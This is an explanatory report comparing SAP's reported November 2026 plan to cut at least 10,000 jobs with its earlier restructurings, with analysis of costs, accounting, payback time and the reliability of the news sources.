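# SAP's reported 2026 AI job cuts compared with its earlier AI-linked restructurings

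## SAP and its restructurings before 2024

SAP is a German software company based in Walldorf. Large organisations use its programs to run their finances, purchasing, personnel and supply chains. The company has restructured several times since 2015, and from 2024 on it has given artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that SAP was preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs to rebuild its business around AI. SAP has not confirmed the plan. How much of this is new depends on what SAP did in earlier rounds and on what a figure like "10,000 jobs" measures, because companies and newspapers use such phrases to mean different things.

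### From licences to subscriptions

SAP's core product is S/4HANA, the system in which customers keep their accounts, orders and stock. SAP also sells many other products, including SuccessFactors for personnel and payroll, Ariba for purchasing and Concur for travel expenses. At the start of 2019, SAP (2019) reported more than 425,000 customers. A year later, SAP (2020) said that 77 percent of the world's transaction revenue touches one of its systems, a marketing figure that nonetheless gives an idea of the company's reach.

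For decades SAP mainly sold licences. Customers paid once for the right to install the software on their own computers, then paid a yearly fee for support. Under a cloud subscription, SAP provides the software over the internet and customers pay for as long as they use it. Each customer brings in less money at first, though possibly more over the years, and SAP bears the cost of running the machines. SAP's *Fourth-Quarter and Full-Year 2019 Preliminary Results Release* (2020) puts gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, at 68.2 percent in the cloud business and 87.5 percent in licences and support. A customer who moves to the cloud can therefore lower SAP's average margin even while total sales grow. CRN's *SAP Plans Restructuring That Includes 4,400 Job Cuts* named this pressure on margins as part of the background to the 2019 programme.

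SAP's cloud revenue passed its licence revenue in 2018, at €4.99 billion against €4.65 billion, although support fees still brought in more than both together. SAP (2024) reported cloud revenue of €13.7 billion for 2023. In its integrated report for 2020, SAP had expected licence revenue to keep falling and operating profit to stay flat or dip for two years. It also expected the faster switch to the cloud to lower its 2023 operating margin by 4 to 5 percentage points compared with its earlier target.

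Before 2024, SAP had two reasons to restructure that were unrelated to AI. It needed people who could run software as a service more than people who could sell and maintain installed copies, and it had to protect its profit margin during the transition. Both reasons still applied in 2024, so AI was at most an additional reason for the job cuts that SAP later attributed to it.

In September 2023 SAP launched Joule, an AI assistant built into its programs. Early in 2024 its chief executive, Christian Klein, told shareholders that SAP would invest almost €1 billion over two years in AI uses for customers. SAP sells these functions under the name Business AI. They are an attractive product for SAP because its programs already hold the orders, invoices and personnel files that an office assistant would need to be useful.

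AI also threatens SAP's business. Vendors often price business software by the number of users, and a customer whose AI agents handle invoices may need fewer human users. AI that writes software cheaply could also help customers or new competitors build what SAP now rents out. The worry about cheap substitutes predates the current AI boom. In its 2020 report, SAP listed rivals that give away software and intellectual property among the risks to its products, in a group of risks whose probability it rated as remote. The mood in the trade press has since changed. Human Resources Director's *SAP explores 10,000 job cuts as AI disrupts its business model* (2026) presents SAP as a seller of AI tools that may now be restructuring because of them. This is a journalist's framing, not evidence that customers are leaving, but it explains why investors and staff see both an opportunity and a threat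 when SAP mentions AI in an announcement.

### What a job cut is

A hypothetical company announces a restructuring with 100 affected positions, meaning jobs that will end or change. Of the people in them, 70 leave and 30 retrain for other work in the company. The company also hires 75 people that year, so its headcount, the number of employees at a given date, rises by 5.

A restructuring could cut 100 jobs and lead to 70 departures while the company's total workforce grows, so comparing job cuts in one programme with departures in another is misleading. Dina (2026) wrote in *SAP ‘continuously reviews its organization’ as 10,000 job cuts loom* that SAP's 2024 overhaul removed about 10,000 roles. Klein had told shareholders that the overhaul's restructuring component would focus on "reskilling and voluntary exits", so the number of roles removed cannot be treated as the number of people who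 left.

In March 2015, SAP planned to cut 2,250 jobs and create 2,200, a net reduction of 50, according to the database of large restructurings kept by the EU agency Eurofound (2015). Four years later, however, an SAP spokesman put the 2015 cuts at 3,000, as Rousseau (2019) reported for the news agency AFP. The figures may differ because Eurofound recorded the plan when it was announced, while the spokesman was looking back.

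Headcount is also a weak measure of job cuts because it rises when SAP buys a company and falls when SAP sells one, even if no jobs are created or cut. SAP counts employees in full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one.

SAP has to book the cost of a restructuring programme as an expense once it is committed to the payments, but it may not pay the cash until much later, especially for early retirement. If the 70 leavers in the example sign their agreements in December and collect their severance pay in the spring, the expense falls in one year and the payment in the next. Adding the expense and the payment together would count the same money twice.

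SAP reports operating profit both under international accounting rules (IFRS) and as an adjusted, non-IFRS figure. The adjusted figure excludes restructuring expense but reflects the lower wage bill afterwards, so it shows the savings from a restructuring without the cost.

The last distinction is between voluntary leave and compulsory redundancy. In a compulsory redundancy, the employer dismisses someone because it no longer needs the job. In a voluntary leave programme, it offers a group of employees severance pay or early retirement, which they may accept or refuse. Employees who fear worse terms later may feel some pressure to accept, but the decision is still theirs.

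If a company had found that AI could do certain jobs, offering early retirement to older staff would be an imprecise way to cut those jobs, because the people who accept are those whom the terms suit, and AI may not be able to do their work. The company can limit the offer to certain departments or move the remaining staff around afterwards. Still, when many departures are voluntary, it is harder to infer from them which work the employer thought it could do without.

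### The 2019 programme

SAP announced its first company-wide restructuring since 2015 on 29 January 2019, with its 2018 results. It said in the results release that it aimed to "further simplify company structures and processes" and to keep its organisation, skills and spending in line with what customers wanted. SAP expected restructuring expense of €800 million to €950 million, mostly in the first quarter, and savings of €750 million to €850 million a year from 2020. It planned to invest the savings in growth areas.

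The release doesn't give the number of jobs. SAP spokesman Benjamin Nickel told AFP that the company expected to cut 4,400 jobs, mostly in Germany and the United States. TechCentral.ie's *SAP restructuring to focus on cloud* attributes the same figure to Bill McDermott, then the chief executive, but describes the jobs as "affected". The figure is about 4.6 percent of SAP's headcount of 96,498 at the end of 2018.

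The chief financial officer, Luka Mucic, called the programme completely voluntary. techpartner.news' *SAP to slash 4400 staff in company-wide restructure* quotes a spokesperson as saying that SAP planned early retirement in Germany, the United States, France and Canada, and voluntary redundancy in Germany and various other countries. The spokesperson denied that the aim was to shrink the company and expected it to pass 100,000 employees within the year.

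According to CIO Dive, McDermott called the restructuring a "growth company move, not a cost-cutting move" and promised to put every dollar of savings back into jobs. There was some reason to doubt him, because AFP linked the programme to stagnant profits and SAP's profit after tax had risen by only 1 percent in 2018, although operating profit was up 17 percent.

AI had a small part in this restructuring. SAP's release mentions it chiefly in describing the Leonardo product line, alongside blockchain and the Internet of Things, and not in the passage that explains the restructuring. McDermott did list AI among the fields to which SAP was moving its people, along with databases, cloud, blockchain and quantum computing. Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in World* (2019) likewise records that new recruits were to join teams for AI, the Internet of Things and quantum computing. These accounts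 present AI as a field in which SAP wanted to hire, not as a reason it could manage with fewer employees.

The programme cost more than SAP had forecast. Restructuring expense for 2019 came to €1,128 million, nearly a fifth above the top of the expected range. Almost all of it must belong to this programme, since SAP booked only €19 million for restructuring in 2018 and minus €3 million in 2020. The negative figure suggests that SAP had set aside a little too much. If 4,400 people took the offers, the average cost was about €256,000 each.

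SAP reported restructuring payouts of €784 million for 2019, about €344 million less than the restructuring expense. The release does not make clear whether the €784 million is the year's total or only the increase over 2018, but the difference is probably small because SAP did so little restructuring in 2018. IFRS operating profit fell by 21 percent to €4.50 billion, while non-IFRS operating profit rose by 15 percent to €8.21 billion. Restructuring accounted for about 30 percent of the gap between the two profit figures, and share-based pay for nearly half.

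The 2019 programme changed who worked at SAP but did not shrink the company, which had 100,330 employees at the end of the year, 3,832 more than a year before. The spokesperson had forecast an increase, and it came partly from SAP's purchase of Qualtrics, an American maker of survey software. The purchase was completed on 23 January 2019, so Qualtrics staff are counted only in the later figure. If all 4,400 planned cuts led to departures, about 8,200 people must have joined SAP through hiring or the purchase, not counting replacements for ordinary turnover.

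### The January 2023 round

The next round was smaller. On 26 January 2023, SAP announced that it would cut 3,000 jobs, or 2.5 percent of its workforce. *SAP to cut 3,000 jobs, explore Qualtrics stake sale*, a Reuters report in The Star, attributes the cuts to SAP's aim of lowering costs and focusing on its cloud business. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon also announced thousands of layoffs in the same period, as they prepared for a weaker economy.

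The same day, SAP announced that it was exploring a sale of its remaining stake in Qualtrics, and it completed the sale in June. The sale reduced SAP's headcount in 2023, whereas Qualtrics had increased it in 2019. Any fall in SAP's total during 2023 would therefore include employees who kept their jobs but no longer worked for SAP.

An "AI-linked" restructuring may cut jobs to pay for AI products and the people who build them, or because AI now does part of the work. The 2019 programme is AI-linked only in the first sense, and only loosely, since AI was one item in a list of fashionable technologies and absent from SAP's written reasons. The 2023 round is not AI-linked in either sense. SAP emphasised AI in the 2024 programme. Klein wrote of shifting resources to Business AI, and Eurofound also lists "AI-driven efficiencies" among the programme's aims.

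### Later events

- **23 January 2024:** SAP announced a company-wide restructuring, the 2024 programme, which Eurofound first recorded as a cut of 8,000 jobs by the end of March 2025.
- **July 2025:** SAP announced that it would remove 1 to 2 percent of its jobs each year, the yearly cuts.
- **26 November 2026:** Bloomberg reported the plan to cut at least 10,000 jobs, which Dina put at 9 percent of staff or more.

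## What has been reported about the 2026 plan

Most public information about the reported 2026 plan comes from one Bloomberg article by Christina Kyriasoglou, published on 26 November 2026. She cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A day later, the German business weekly WirtschaftsWoche added details from its own insider sources. Other outlets mostly repeated Bloomberg's report.

### Bloomberg's claims

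SAP is preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs, or at least 9 percent of its workforce of more than 110,000, according to Dina's summary of the article for the technology site The Next Web. Bloomberg's sources added that SAP had not settled the final number and that it could change after talks with staff representatives. Because the talks could lower the number as well as raise it, the 10,000 is better read as what SAP had in mind in late November than as a firm minimum.

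The "at least 9 percent" figure is probably the 10,000 job cuts divided by a rounded headcount, not something the insiders knew separately. SAP employed roughly 113,000 people at the end of September 2026, according to a report by the news agency dpa-AFX on BÖRSE ONLINE. Ten thousand is 8.8 percent of that number but 9.1 percent of 110,000.

Bloomberg also reported that SAP had asked every department to find cuts, though outlets described the request differently. Cornelißen (2026), in *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen*, wrote for the German site KIberblick that departments have to show where they can save jobs. Deutscher (2026), in *SAP reportedly plans to lay off 10,000+ employees amid AI push*, described a search for ways to reduce costs, which could include less travel or fewer contractors. In both accounts the request went to the whole company, so it looks more like a savings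 target divided among departments than a list of tasks that AI has taken over, though SAP may have told managers to look for such tasks.

The plan focuses mainly on product and engineering, and on sales. The board members responsible for these areas are leaving by March 2027. Cornelißen points out that Bloomberg names development as a focus this time, unlike in 2024. He also relays Bloomberg's explanation for the plan, which is that Klein wants to fundamentally change how SAP develops and sells software and to build AI tools more deeply into its applications.

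That motive could link the plan to AI in either sense. Building AI into its products gives SAP a reason to want different developers, and perhaps to cut other jobs to pay for them. Changing how SAP develops software could mean that smaller teams with AI coding tools produce the same amount. Deutscher mentions only the work on AI features. Human Resources Director compares SAP with Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, which it says cited "AI-driven efficiencies" for similar cuts, but that is the reason those companies gave, not a finding about SAP.

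### What other newsrooms found

WirtschaftsWoche published its article on 27 November. In Cornelißen's summary, one insider told the magazine that lists were already circulating and that the plans had become concrete some weeks earlier. The quotas vary by area, with some departments due to lose up to 20 percent of their jobs. SAP would announce the programme around the time of its annual results in late January 2027. A staff representative confirmed this timing to the magazine, but Cornelißen does not say that the representative confirmed the quotas.

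He doesn't explain what the lists contain either. If they name employees, SAP is far along in carrying out the plan, but if they list teams or posts, they may only be the departments' answers to the request Bloomberg described.

A quota of 20 percent is compatible with a company-wide cut of 9 percent. If a quarter of SAP's 113,000 employees worked in departments with that quota, the highest, those departments would lose 5,650 jobs. The rest of the company would need to lose 4,350, about 5 percent of its jobs, to reach 10,000. This split is hypothetical, but it shows how much an employee's risk could depend on their department.

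The Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich daily, obtained information about hiring. According to *SAP erwägt den Abbau von mehr als 10'000 Stellen* (2026), an article in the Swiss IT trade publication Netzwoche, Klein said SAP needs 400 to 500 additional data scientists. SAP also needs more people to introduce new products at its customers. Netzwoche infers that total headcount could stay stable despite the cuts. If everyone in 10,000 affected positions left, 500 data scientists would replace only 5 percent of them, and SAP would have to hire about 9,500 other people to keep its headcount level. Netzwoche gives no number for the staff who would work with customers.

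It is doubtful that another large newsroom has independently confirmed the total. *SAP eyes 10,000 job cuts in AI-driven restructuring* (2026), published by the Pakistani newspaper The News International, reports that Reuters confirmed the news on 27 November through sources familiar with the matter. But news agencies often pass on a competitor's exclusive with its attribution, and a quick rewrite can misreport that as confirmation. Cornelißen, who lists his sources, cites neither Reuters nor the Financial Times. Netzwoche and Deutscher don't credit the Financial Times with any finding about the plan either. There is therefore only a weak basis for counting Reuters as a second source, and no good basis for counting the Financial Times.

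Much of the remaining coverage reprints news agency reports. trend.at's *SAP soll Abbau von rund 10 Prozent aller Jobs planen* (2026) carries a text from the Austrian agency APA that begins with the same sentence as the dpa-AFX report. On 27 November, trend.at still reported that SAP had not yet made a statement, although dpa-AFX had quoted one the day before.

Some outlets also slightly overstated the size of the reported cut, which is about one job in eleven. Human Resources Director rounded it up to roughly one in ten. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *10.000 Stellen weniger?* put it at one in nine, or 11 percent, which would be more than 12,500 jobs. Deutscher changed the meaning more seriously by writing that SAP plans to "lay off" at least 10,000 employees, because Bloomberg reported a cut in positions, not a number of departures.

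### SAP's replies

SAP would not tell Bloomberg whether it planned any cuts. It said only that it "continuously reviews its organization" to keep it in line with its strategy and its customers' needs. That statement doesn't mention AI and would have been equally true in any year since 2015.

SAP then issued a longer statement, which dpa-AFX quoted in German on 26 November. SAP said that AI was rapidly changing its business environment, so it was reviewing how its organisation and workforce had to develop, and that roles and functions would naturally change as part of this. It said it had made no decisions on further measures beyond that and did not comment on speculation. SAP gave WirtschaftsWoche the same wording and also told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that it had not decided anything.

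SAP did not deny the report. Its "no decisions" statement is consistent with everything Bloomberg and WirtschaftsWoche reported, because a company can draw up a plan, set quotas and prepare for negotiations before its board formally decides. The statement is equally consistent with SAP later shrinking or dropping the plan. A company about to negotiate with its works council also has good reason to present the outcome as open.

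In the longer statement, SAP itself connected AI with changes in its workforce, but only in very general terms. It named no task that AI now performs and no group of employees whose work has become unnecessary.

### Asam's remarks and the third-quarter results

The week before Bloomberg's article, SAP's chief financial officer, Dominik Asam, said at a Morgan Stanley conference that "our headcount has increased a little bit over the course of the year," Dina reports. He added that he "would be really surprised" if that trend did not reverse.

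These remarks are the strongest evidence that SAP's workforce will shrink, because a named executive responsible for the company's budget made them to investors. They are much weaker evidence for the reported plan, because Dina's account of them gives no number of jobs or date, and SAP could reduce headcount without a new programme. It had already frozen hiring in July 2026, and the yearly cuts of 1 to 2 percent alone would remove 1,130 to 2,260 jobs from a workforce of 113,000 if SAP did not refill them.

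Asam's expectation also conflicts with Netzwoche's suggestion that headcount could stay stable. Both could prove right at different times, for example if SAP cut jobs in 2027 and hired later. For the near term, Asam's view deserves more weight because Netzwoche was inferring from mostly unquantified hiring needs.

SAP's business was growing when the report appeared. Its third-quarter revenue rose 13 percent to €10.3 billion, including €6.7 billion from cloud services, and operating profit rose 18 percent, according to Human Resources Director. Deutscher adds that sales and adjusted profit beat analysts' expectations, as did the cloud backlog of €24.11 billion, which is contracted revenue that SAP has not yet earned.

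Given these figures, falling sales can't explain the plan. The figures don't settle whether AI threatens SAP's business, because a backlog consists of contracts already signed and would fall only later if customers began to look elsewhere. Investors were evidently less confident than the results might suggest, as SAP's share price had fallen by about 6 percent over twelve months. Human Resources Director linked the stock's sharp drops to worries about AI's effect on the company's business model. SAP could want to cut jobs because it sees the same danger, wants a higher margin, or needs money for AI, and a good quarter is compatible with all three.

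### How far unnamed insiders can be trusted

Anonymous sources are often the only way to learn of a restructuring before a company announces it, because employees who speak openly about confidential plans risk their jobs. Insiders with access to the planning can establish that SAP was discussing a cut of a particular size at a particular time. Bloomberg relied on more than one person, and the details from WirtschaftsWoche make the whole story harder to dismiss as a rumour. WirtschaftsWoche's insider described quotas and a planning history that do not appear in accounts of Bloomberg's article, so the insider was probably not just repeating Bloomberg's report from the day before.

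The two newsrooms may still have spoken to some of the same people. Readers also can't judge how much each insider saw. A department head, for example, would know the quota for one department but might know the company-wide total only secondhand. Cornelißen's account cites only one insider for the quotas of up to 20 percent, so they are less well supported than the January date.

Sources may also have motives for leaking a high number. A manager might want the eventual number to look moderate by comparison, and an employee might want to stir up resistance before the talks begin. There is no evidence that either happened here. The possibility matters mainly for the figure of 10,000, the part of the story most open to negotiation.

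Even well-placed insiders cannot establish that SAP will carry out the plan, because the people who must approve and negotiate it have not finished. According to Human Resources Director, SAP had not yet presented the plans to employee representatives when the report appeared. Insiders also cannot settle whether AI is the real reason for the cuts. They can repeat management's internal explanation, but showing that AI has reduced the amount of work takes evidence on output and staffing, and a planning document may contain only an assumption that it has.

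### Missing information and the expected timetable

No cost figure for the plan has emerged, but dpa-AFX reported an estimate of its benefits by Toby Ogg, an analyst at JPMorgan. Ogg assumed that each employee costs SAP a total of €150,000 a year. Having 10,000 fewer employees would then save €1.5 billion a year, and if SAP reinvested half of that, its adjusted operating profit would rise by €750 million. He expects the full effect from about 2028.

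These are an analyst's assumptions, not SAP's targets. The €750 million is adjusted profit, so it excludes severance pay. The calculation also assumes that SAP eliminates all 10,000 salaries. If 3,000 of those employees retrained and stayed, the yearly saving would fall to €1.05 billion and the gain after reinvestment to €525 million.

The split by country has not been reported either. Cornelißen notes that none of the reports gives a number for Germany. Deutscher suggests that the cuts may fall mainly on other countries, because Bloomberg reported a German job guarantee through 2028, but others dispute that this guarantee exists. WirtschaftsWoche's insider said that the more people volunteer to leave in Germany, the fewer have to go in the United States. If that is right, SAP may have a global target without a fixed split by country.

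For the same reason, nobody can yet say what share of the exits will be voluntary. WirtschaftsWoche expects SAP to use voluntary leave and early retirement in Germany, as it did in 2024, but that expectation also relies on the disputed guarantee. The terms of any offer are unknown, and they would affect how many employees volunteer and the cost.

The only figure for planned hiring is Klein's 400 to 500 data scientists, so the net change in jobs cannot be calculated from the reported cut. Planned hiring is therefore the largest gap in the information needed to estimate SAP's size afterwards.

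The timetable is firmer. SAP announced its 2019, 2023 and 2024 restructurings in late January, and both WirtschaftsWoche's insider and the staff representative expect an announcement at the same time in 2027. The 2024 programme took more than a year, and Ogg expects the full savings from the new plan in 2028, which implies that many departures would stretch across 2027. If SAP does announce the plan in January, he expects it to cover the cost with the cash it generates that year.

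## Size and cost of the 2024 programme and the yearly cuts that followed

The cost of the 2024 programme is known, unlike that of the reported 2026 plan. SAP published an estimate at the start and revised it as employees responded to its offers. The final cost was about 60 percent above the first estimate, while the number of affected positions rose by only 13 to 25 percent.

### The January 2024 announcement

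SAP announced the programme on 23 January 2024, in the kind of notice that EU law requires for news likely to move a share price. It expected the programme to affect about 8,000 positions, a little over 7 percent of its headcount at the time, and to cover most of them through voluntary leave and retraining (SAP, 2024). It estimated that the restructuring would cost around €2 billion. It expected to end the year with about as many employees as it had in January because it planned to reinvest in growth areas.

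The notice links the programme to AI in two ways. SAP wanted to focus on growth areas, "in particular Business AI", which is a reason to move money and people towards AI products. It also wanted to reorganise its operations to gain "organizational synergies" and "AI-driven efficiencies", and to let revenue grow faster than costs. "AI-driven efficiencies" implies that AI would take over some of the work, or at least speed it up.

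SAP did not say how many of the 8,000 positions belonged to each reason, so the announcement gives no basis for estimating how many it changed because of AI. Organisational synergies, one of the reasons, do not require AI. For example, Klein told analysts in July 2024 that SAP had combined the separate operations teams of its chief operating officers and centralised the running of its cloud.

SAP also lowered its 2025 target for non-IFRS operating profit from about €11.5 billion to about €10.0 billion, because it had started to count share-based pay (shares and similar awards given to staff) as a cost in its adjusted figure. That change took about €2 billion off the target, while the restructuring programme added about €0.5 billion. SAP said that the new target reflected both the programme's savings and the reinvestment, so the €0.5 billion is probably what remains after SAP has spent part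 of the savings on new staff.

### Why the programme grew

The programme's cost first rose within three months. SAP booked €2.24 billion in the first quarter of 2024, more than it had expected to spend on the whole programme. *SAP Q1 2024 Results* (2024), published in E3 Magazine, a trade magazine for SAP users, cites two reasons Asam gave the business daily Handelsblatt. More US employees had signed up for early retirement than SAP expected, and SAP's share price had risen, so departing employees received more for their share options. The number of affected positions was still 8,000.

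SAP made the larger revision on its results call on 22 July 2024, raising the number of affected positions to between 9,000 and 10,000 and the expected expense to about €3 billion (SAP, 2024). Asam attributed the extra expense mainly to the "positive reception" of the voluntary leave programmes. When UBS analyst Michael Briest remarked that such a large increase looked more like a European programme than an American one, Asam agreed that more people than planned were leaving through Germany's "relatively expensive" early retirement scheme.

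The German numbers support him. Eurofound recorded in April 2024 that SAP expected to cut about 4,100 positions at its European sites, about 2,600 of them in Germany. About 3,500 employees eventually left in Germany, according to *Like brushing your teeth* (2025), an article on the German technology news site heise online. The difference of about 900 people could account for about 45% to 90% of the 1,000 to 2,000 job cuts that SAP added to the programme in July.

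SAP could have kept the programme at its original size by turning volunteers away. Asam explained that employees in Germany first registered their interest, SAP then accepted or refused them, and those it accepted could still decide to stay. SAP refused people with critical skills if it would have needed to hire a direct replacement, because there was "no business case". It accepted people when it could leave the post empty, hire someone with a scarcer skill, or move the work to a cheaper country.

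This procedure gave SAP more control over who left than the word "voluntary" suggests. Asam described the criteria as skills, location and cost, but did not mention whether AI could do the leaver's work. He also acknowledged that SAP had used "nonvoluntary measures" in some countries, where people had left by early May on average.

He stressed that the higher number of affected positions did not mean all those roles would disappear. SAP kept its year-end headcount target, so each additional departure implied more hiring, which he expected to speed up in the second half. Euronews (2024) kept SAP's wording of 9,000 to 10,000 "positions", but PYMNTS's *SAP* (2024) blurred the distinction by writing of that many employees.

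SAP closed the programme in the first quarter of 2025, as planned. In that quarter's results, SAP (2025) put the total expense at approximately €3.2 billion but did not explain the last €0.2 billion. Asam had said in July that the amount already booked included estimates of how many employees would accept their offers, so a slightly higher acceptance rate could explain the difference.

### From the accounts to the bank

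SAP booked most of the expense long before it paid the money, as a €2.24 billion provision in the first quarter of 2024. SAP (2024) reported an IFRS operating loss of €0.8 billion for the quarter and attributed it to the provision. Non-IFRS operating profit, which excludes restructuring expense, rose 16 percent to €1.53 billion. Restructuring accounted for 97 percent of the difference between the two operating results.

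In the second quarter, SAP booked about €0.6 billion more in restructuring expense, and IFRS operating profit fell by 11 percent to €1.22 billion. For 2024 as a whole, SAP's *Financial Performance* overview reports restructuring expense of €3,144 million, compared with €215 million in 2023. SAP later put the programme's total at €3.2 billion, but the difference is too small to matter for the calculations below. SAP recorded no restructuring expense in the first quarter of 2025, which alone improved IFRS operating profit by €2.2 billion compared with a year earlier.

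The cash payments followed a different timetable. In January 2024 SAP assumed it would pay everything within the year. It paid about €0.5 billion in the second quarter and, as SAP (2024) reported in October, around €0.3 billion in the third. The total for 2024 was €2.5 billion, leaving about €1.7 billion for the first and fourth quarters together. Most of that was probably paid in the fourth quarter, since Asam had expected the bulk of the payments in the second half of the year. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus €0.9 billion in the fourth quarter.

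SAP paid a further €0.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and expected to pay about €0.4 billion in the rest of that year. The three payments add up to the €3.2 billion that SAP had already booked.

The delay came partly from when people left. Asam said in July 2024 that many of the German leavers would stay on the payroll until 31 December. SAP therefore booked the cost of their departure in early or mid-2024 but saved on their wages only from 2025. It had warned in January that the programme would bring only a minor cost benefit in 2024.

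### The cost per position

Dividing the expected expense by the number of affected positions gives the following averages.

| Date of estimate | Affected positions | Restructuring expense | Expense per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about 8,000 | about €2.0 billion | €250,000 |
| April 2024 | about 8,000 | about €2.2 billion | €275,000 |
| July 2024 | 9,000 to 10,000 | about €3.0 billion | €300,000 to €333,000 |
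| April 2025 | 9,000 to 10,000 | about €3.2 billion | €320,000 to €355,000 |

The last row uses the July 2024 range of positions because SAP updated the total expense but not the number of positions. The planned average of €250,000 is close to the roughly €256,000 per job that SAP spent in 2019, so SAP may have expected people to leave on similar terms. The final average was 25 to 39 percent higher than in 2019.

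In July 2024 SAP added 1,000 to 2,000 positions to the programme at an extra cost of €800 million, or €400,000 to €800,000 each, far more than for the original 8,000. SAP is unlikely to have paid that much for every additional leaver. Some of the money probably went to people in the original 8,000 positions, for instance where someone SAP had expected to retrain took early retirement instead, which raises the cost without adding a position.

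These averages are not typical severance payments, because employees who retrain and stay receive no severance. If 2,000 of 10,000 affected employees had stayed, the same €3.2 billion would have paid for 8,000 departures at an average of €400,000. The cost per employee also varies widely between countries. A German employee in their late fifties who stops work several years early costs SAP much more than a younger employee with short service in a country with little employment protection.

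### How long the savings take to cover the cost

In July 2024 SAP raised its target for 2025 non-IFRS operating profit again, from €10.0 billion to €10.2 billion, because it expected the larger programme to save more. That brought the announced extra profit to about €0.7 billion a year. The original plan, with €2 billion of expense and €0.5 billion of extra profit a year, would have paid for itself in four years. With the final expense of €3.2 billion and extra profit of €0.7 billion a year, the payback time is about four and a half years.

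Asam said the July extension would cost SAP about €800 million more and save about €200 million more a year, a factor of four that he called "pretty similar to the overall package". He blamed the slow payback on the high cost of the departures and the need to rehire in some areas.

He expected nearly all the savings to be in place from 1 January 2025. From that date, SAP would need until about mid-2029 to recover the programme's cost. If it starts the reported 2026 plan in early 2027, it will begin paying for a second large programme more than two years before that point.

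A payback time is only a rough guide to whether the programme was worth the money. It treats the €0.7 billion saving as permanent, but someone who takes early retirement at 59 would have left within a few years anyway, and SAP would then have saved that salary without paying anything, unless it had refilled the job. For older leavers, the saving may therefore last little longer than the payback time. The calculation also leaves out tax, the cost of recruiting and training new staff, and any knowledge lost when experienced people leave.

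Other omissions may make the programme look worse than it was. The gain of €0.7 billion is probably already net of the wages of new data scientists and architects (specialists who plan customers' moves to the cloud). If these hires bring in more revenue after 2025, the programme will have earned more than SAP's target for that year suggests, though nobody outside SAP can separate that revenue from the sales it would have made anyway.

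SAP's non-IFRS operating profit for 2025 was €10.42 billion, above the target of €10.2 billion, but the total doesn't show how much came from the programme. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, this profit was €922 million higher than a year before, while the expense for share-based pay, which depends heavily on the share price, fell by €268 million. SAP credited the programme with part of the improvement but didn't give an amount.

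### An illustration for 10,000 jobs in 2026

If each of 10,000 positions cost as much as in the 2024 programme, SAP would need between €3.2 billion and about €3.6 billion. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and SAP has published no comparable figure. If SAP gained €750 million a year, as JPMorgan's Toby Ogg assumed, it would recover the cost in roughly four and a quarter to four and three-quarter years, much the same as in 2024.

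The cost could rise or fall substantially depending on the mix of countries. German volunteers made the 2024 programme more expensive, and WirtschaftsWoche's insider expects each additional volunteer in Germany to reduce the number of cuts in the United States. A popular German offer could therefore make the new plan more expensive without making it larger. But the 2024 scheme was aimed at employees over 55 in Germany, and many of those most willing to leave have already gone. Those who remain may be younger and have shorter service, which would lower the cost of a standard package, though SAP might have to offer better terms to persuade them.

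SAP's share price pushed up the cost of departures in early 2024 but should make them cheaper this time. SAP's *Quarterly Statement Q2 2026* (2026) reports a fall of around €75 per share in the first half of 2026. Employees who leave with share-based awards would receive less for them if the price stayed low.

Fewer people are leaving SAP, however, which could raise the cost. Staff turnover was 5.6 percent in mid-2026, down from 8.2 percent a year earlier, according to the company's half-year report (SAP, 2026). If these are yearly rates, about 6,200 people now leave each year instead of roughly 9,000. SAP can cut a job at no cost when someone resigns and is not replaced, so with fewer such vacancies it would have to pay for more departures. The cost would also depend on how many employees SAP retrains, because moving most people into new roles would cost much less than having nearly everyone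 leave.

In July 2026 SAP estimated its full-year restructuring expense at no more than €20 million. It evidently did not expect then to commit to a large programme before the end of the year. The estimate is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since SAP would record the expense in its 2027 accounts if it announced the cuts in January 2027. The estimate gives little indication of whether managers were already discussing cuts.

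### The yearly cuts from 2025

When Asam presented the enlarged programme in July 2024, he warned analysts not to expect savings on that scale every year. He expected most of the savings to arrive in 2025, followed by "a more gradual grinding" in which expenses would grow at 80 to 90 percent of the rate of revenue. If revenue grew by 10 percent, expenses would grow by 8 to 9 percent. In July 2026, SAP said it expected the same ratio for 2027.

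In July 2025 Klein told the news agency dpa that SAP would make smaller cuts each year instead of large programmes like 2024's. He said the cuts might be 1 percent of jobs in a year, and sometimes 2 percent. Asam compared the practice to brushing one's teeth and told Handelsblatt, "It won't be anything special." SAP still wanted its total workforce to grow.

SAP started the first of the yearly cuts, internally called "Project Mongoose", in September 2025. It had about 109,000 employees at the time, so 1 to 2 percent meant roughly 1,100 to 2,200 jobs. At 2 percent a year, SAP would take a little over four years to reach the 9,000 to 10,000 positions of the 2024 programme. A new cut of at least 10,000 jobs would therefore return SAP to the large programmes that Klein had said the yearly cuts would replace.

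Asked for its reasons, SAP told heise's computer magazine iX that AI and the cloud were profoundly changing its industry, and that it was therefore continuously improving its processes and structures and investing in training and in hiring for growth areas. This explanation is vaguer than the one from January 2024. SAP described AI as a change in the market around it and did not mention efficiencies from AI within the company. Its wording was also softer than its chief executive's. Klein spoke of jobs that SAP would eliminate, while the company wrote of measures expected to "affect" 1 to 2 percent of the workforce, which could include people who move to other roles.

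SAP did not say which countries or departments the first round would affect, how many people it would dismiss, or whether it would use a new performance review system to help decide whose jobs to cut. Heise online reported that an agreement ruled out compulsory redundancies in Germany until 2026, so SAP would probably have to offer severance pay there. The European Works Council objected to the plan, and its chairman suspected that short-term financial targets were the motive.

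The accounts show hardly any cost that can be tied to these cuts. SAP booked restructuring expense of €18 million in the first half of 2025, before Project Mongoose began, and €19 million in the first half of 2026. For all of 2025, SAP's *Financial Performance* overview reports lower restructuring expense than in 2024 but gives no separate cost for the project. At the 2024 average cost per position, restructuring between 1,100 and 2,200 positions would have cost about €350 million to €780 million. At the same average, the €19 million booked in the first half of 2026 would cover fewer than 60 positions.

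One possible explanation is that SAP booked most of the cost of the first round in the second half of 2025. SAP may also have removed many jobs cheaply, by not replacing people who left or by cutting in countries with low severance pay. Or it may treat the severance as an ordinary personnel cost, which would fit Asam's comparison with a daily routine. In that case, the yearly cuts would reduce non-IFRS operating profit when SAP makes them, whereas SAP excluded the €3.2 billion for the 2024 programme from that figure.

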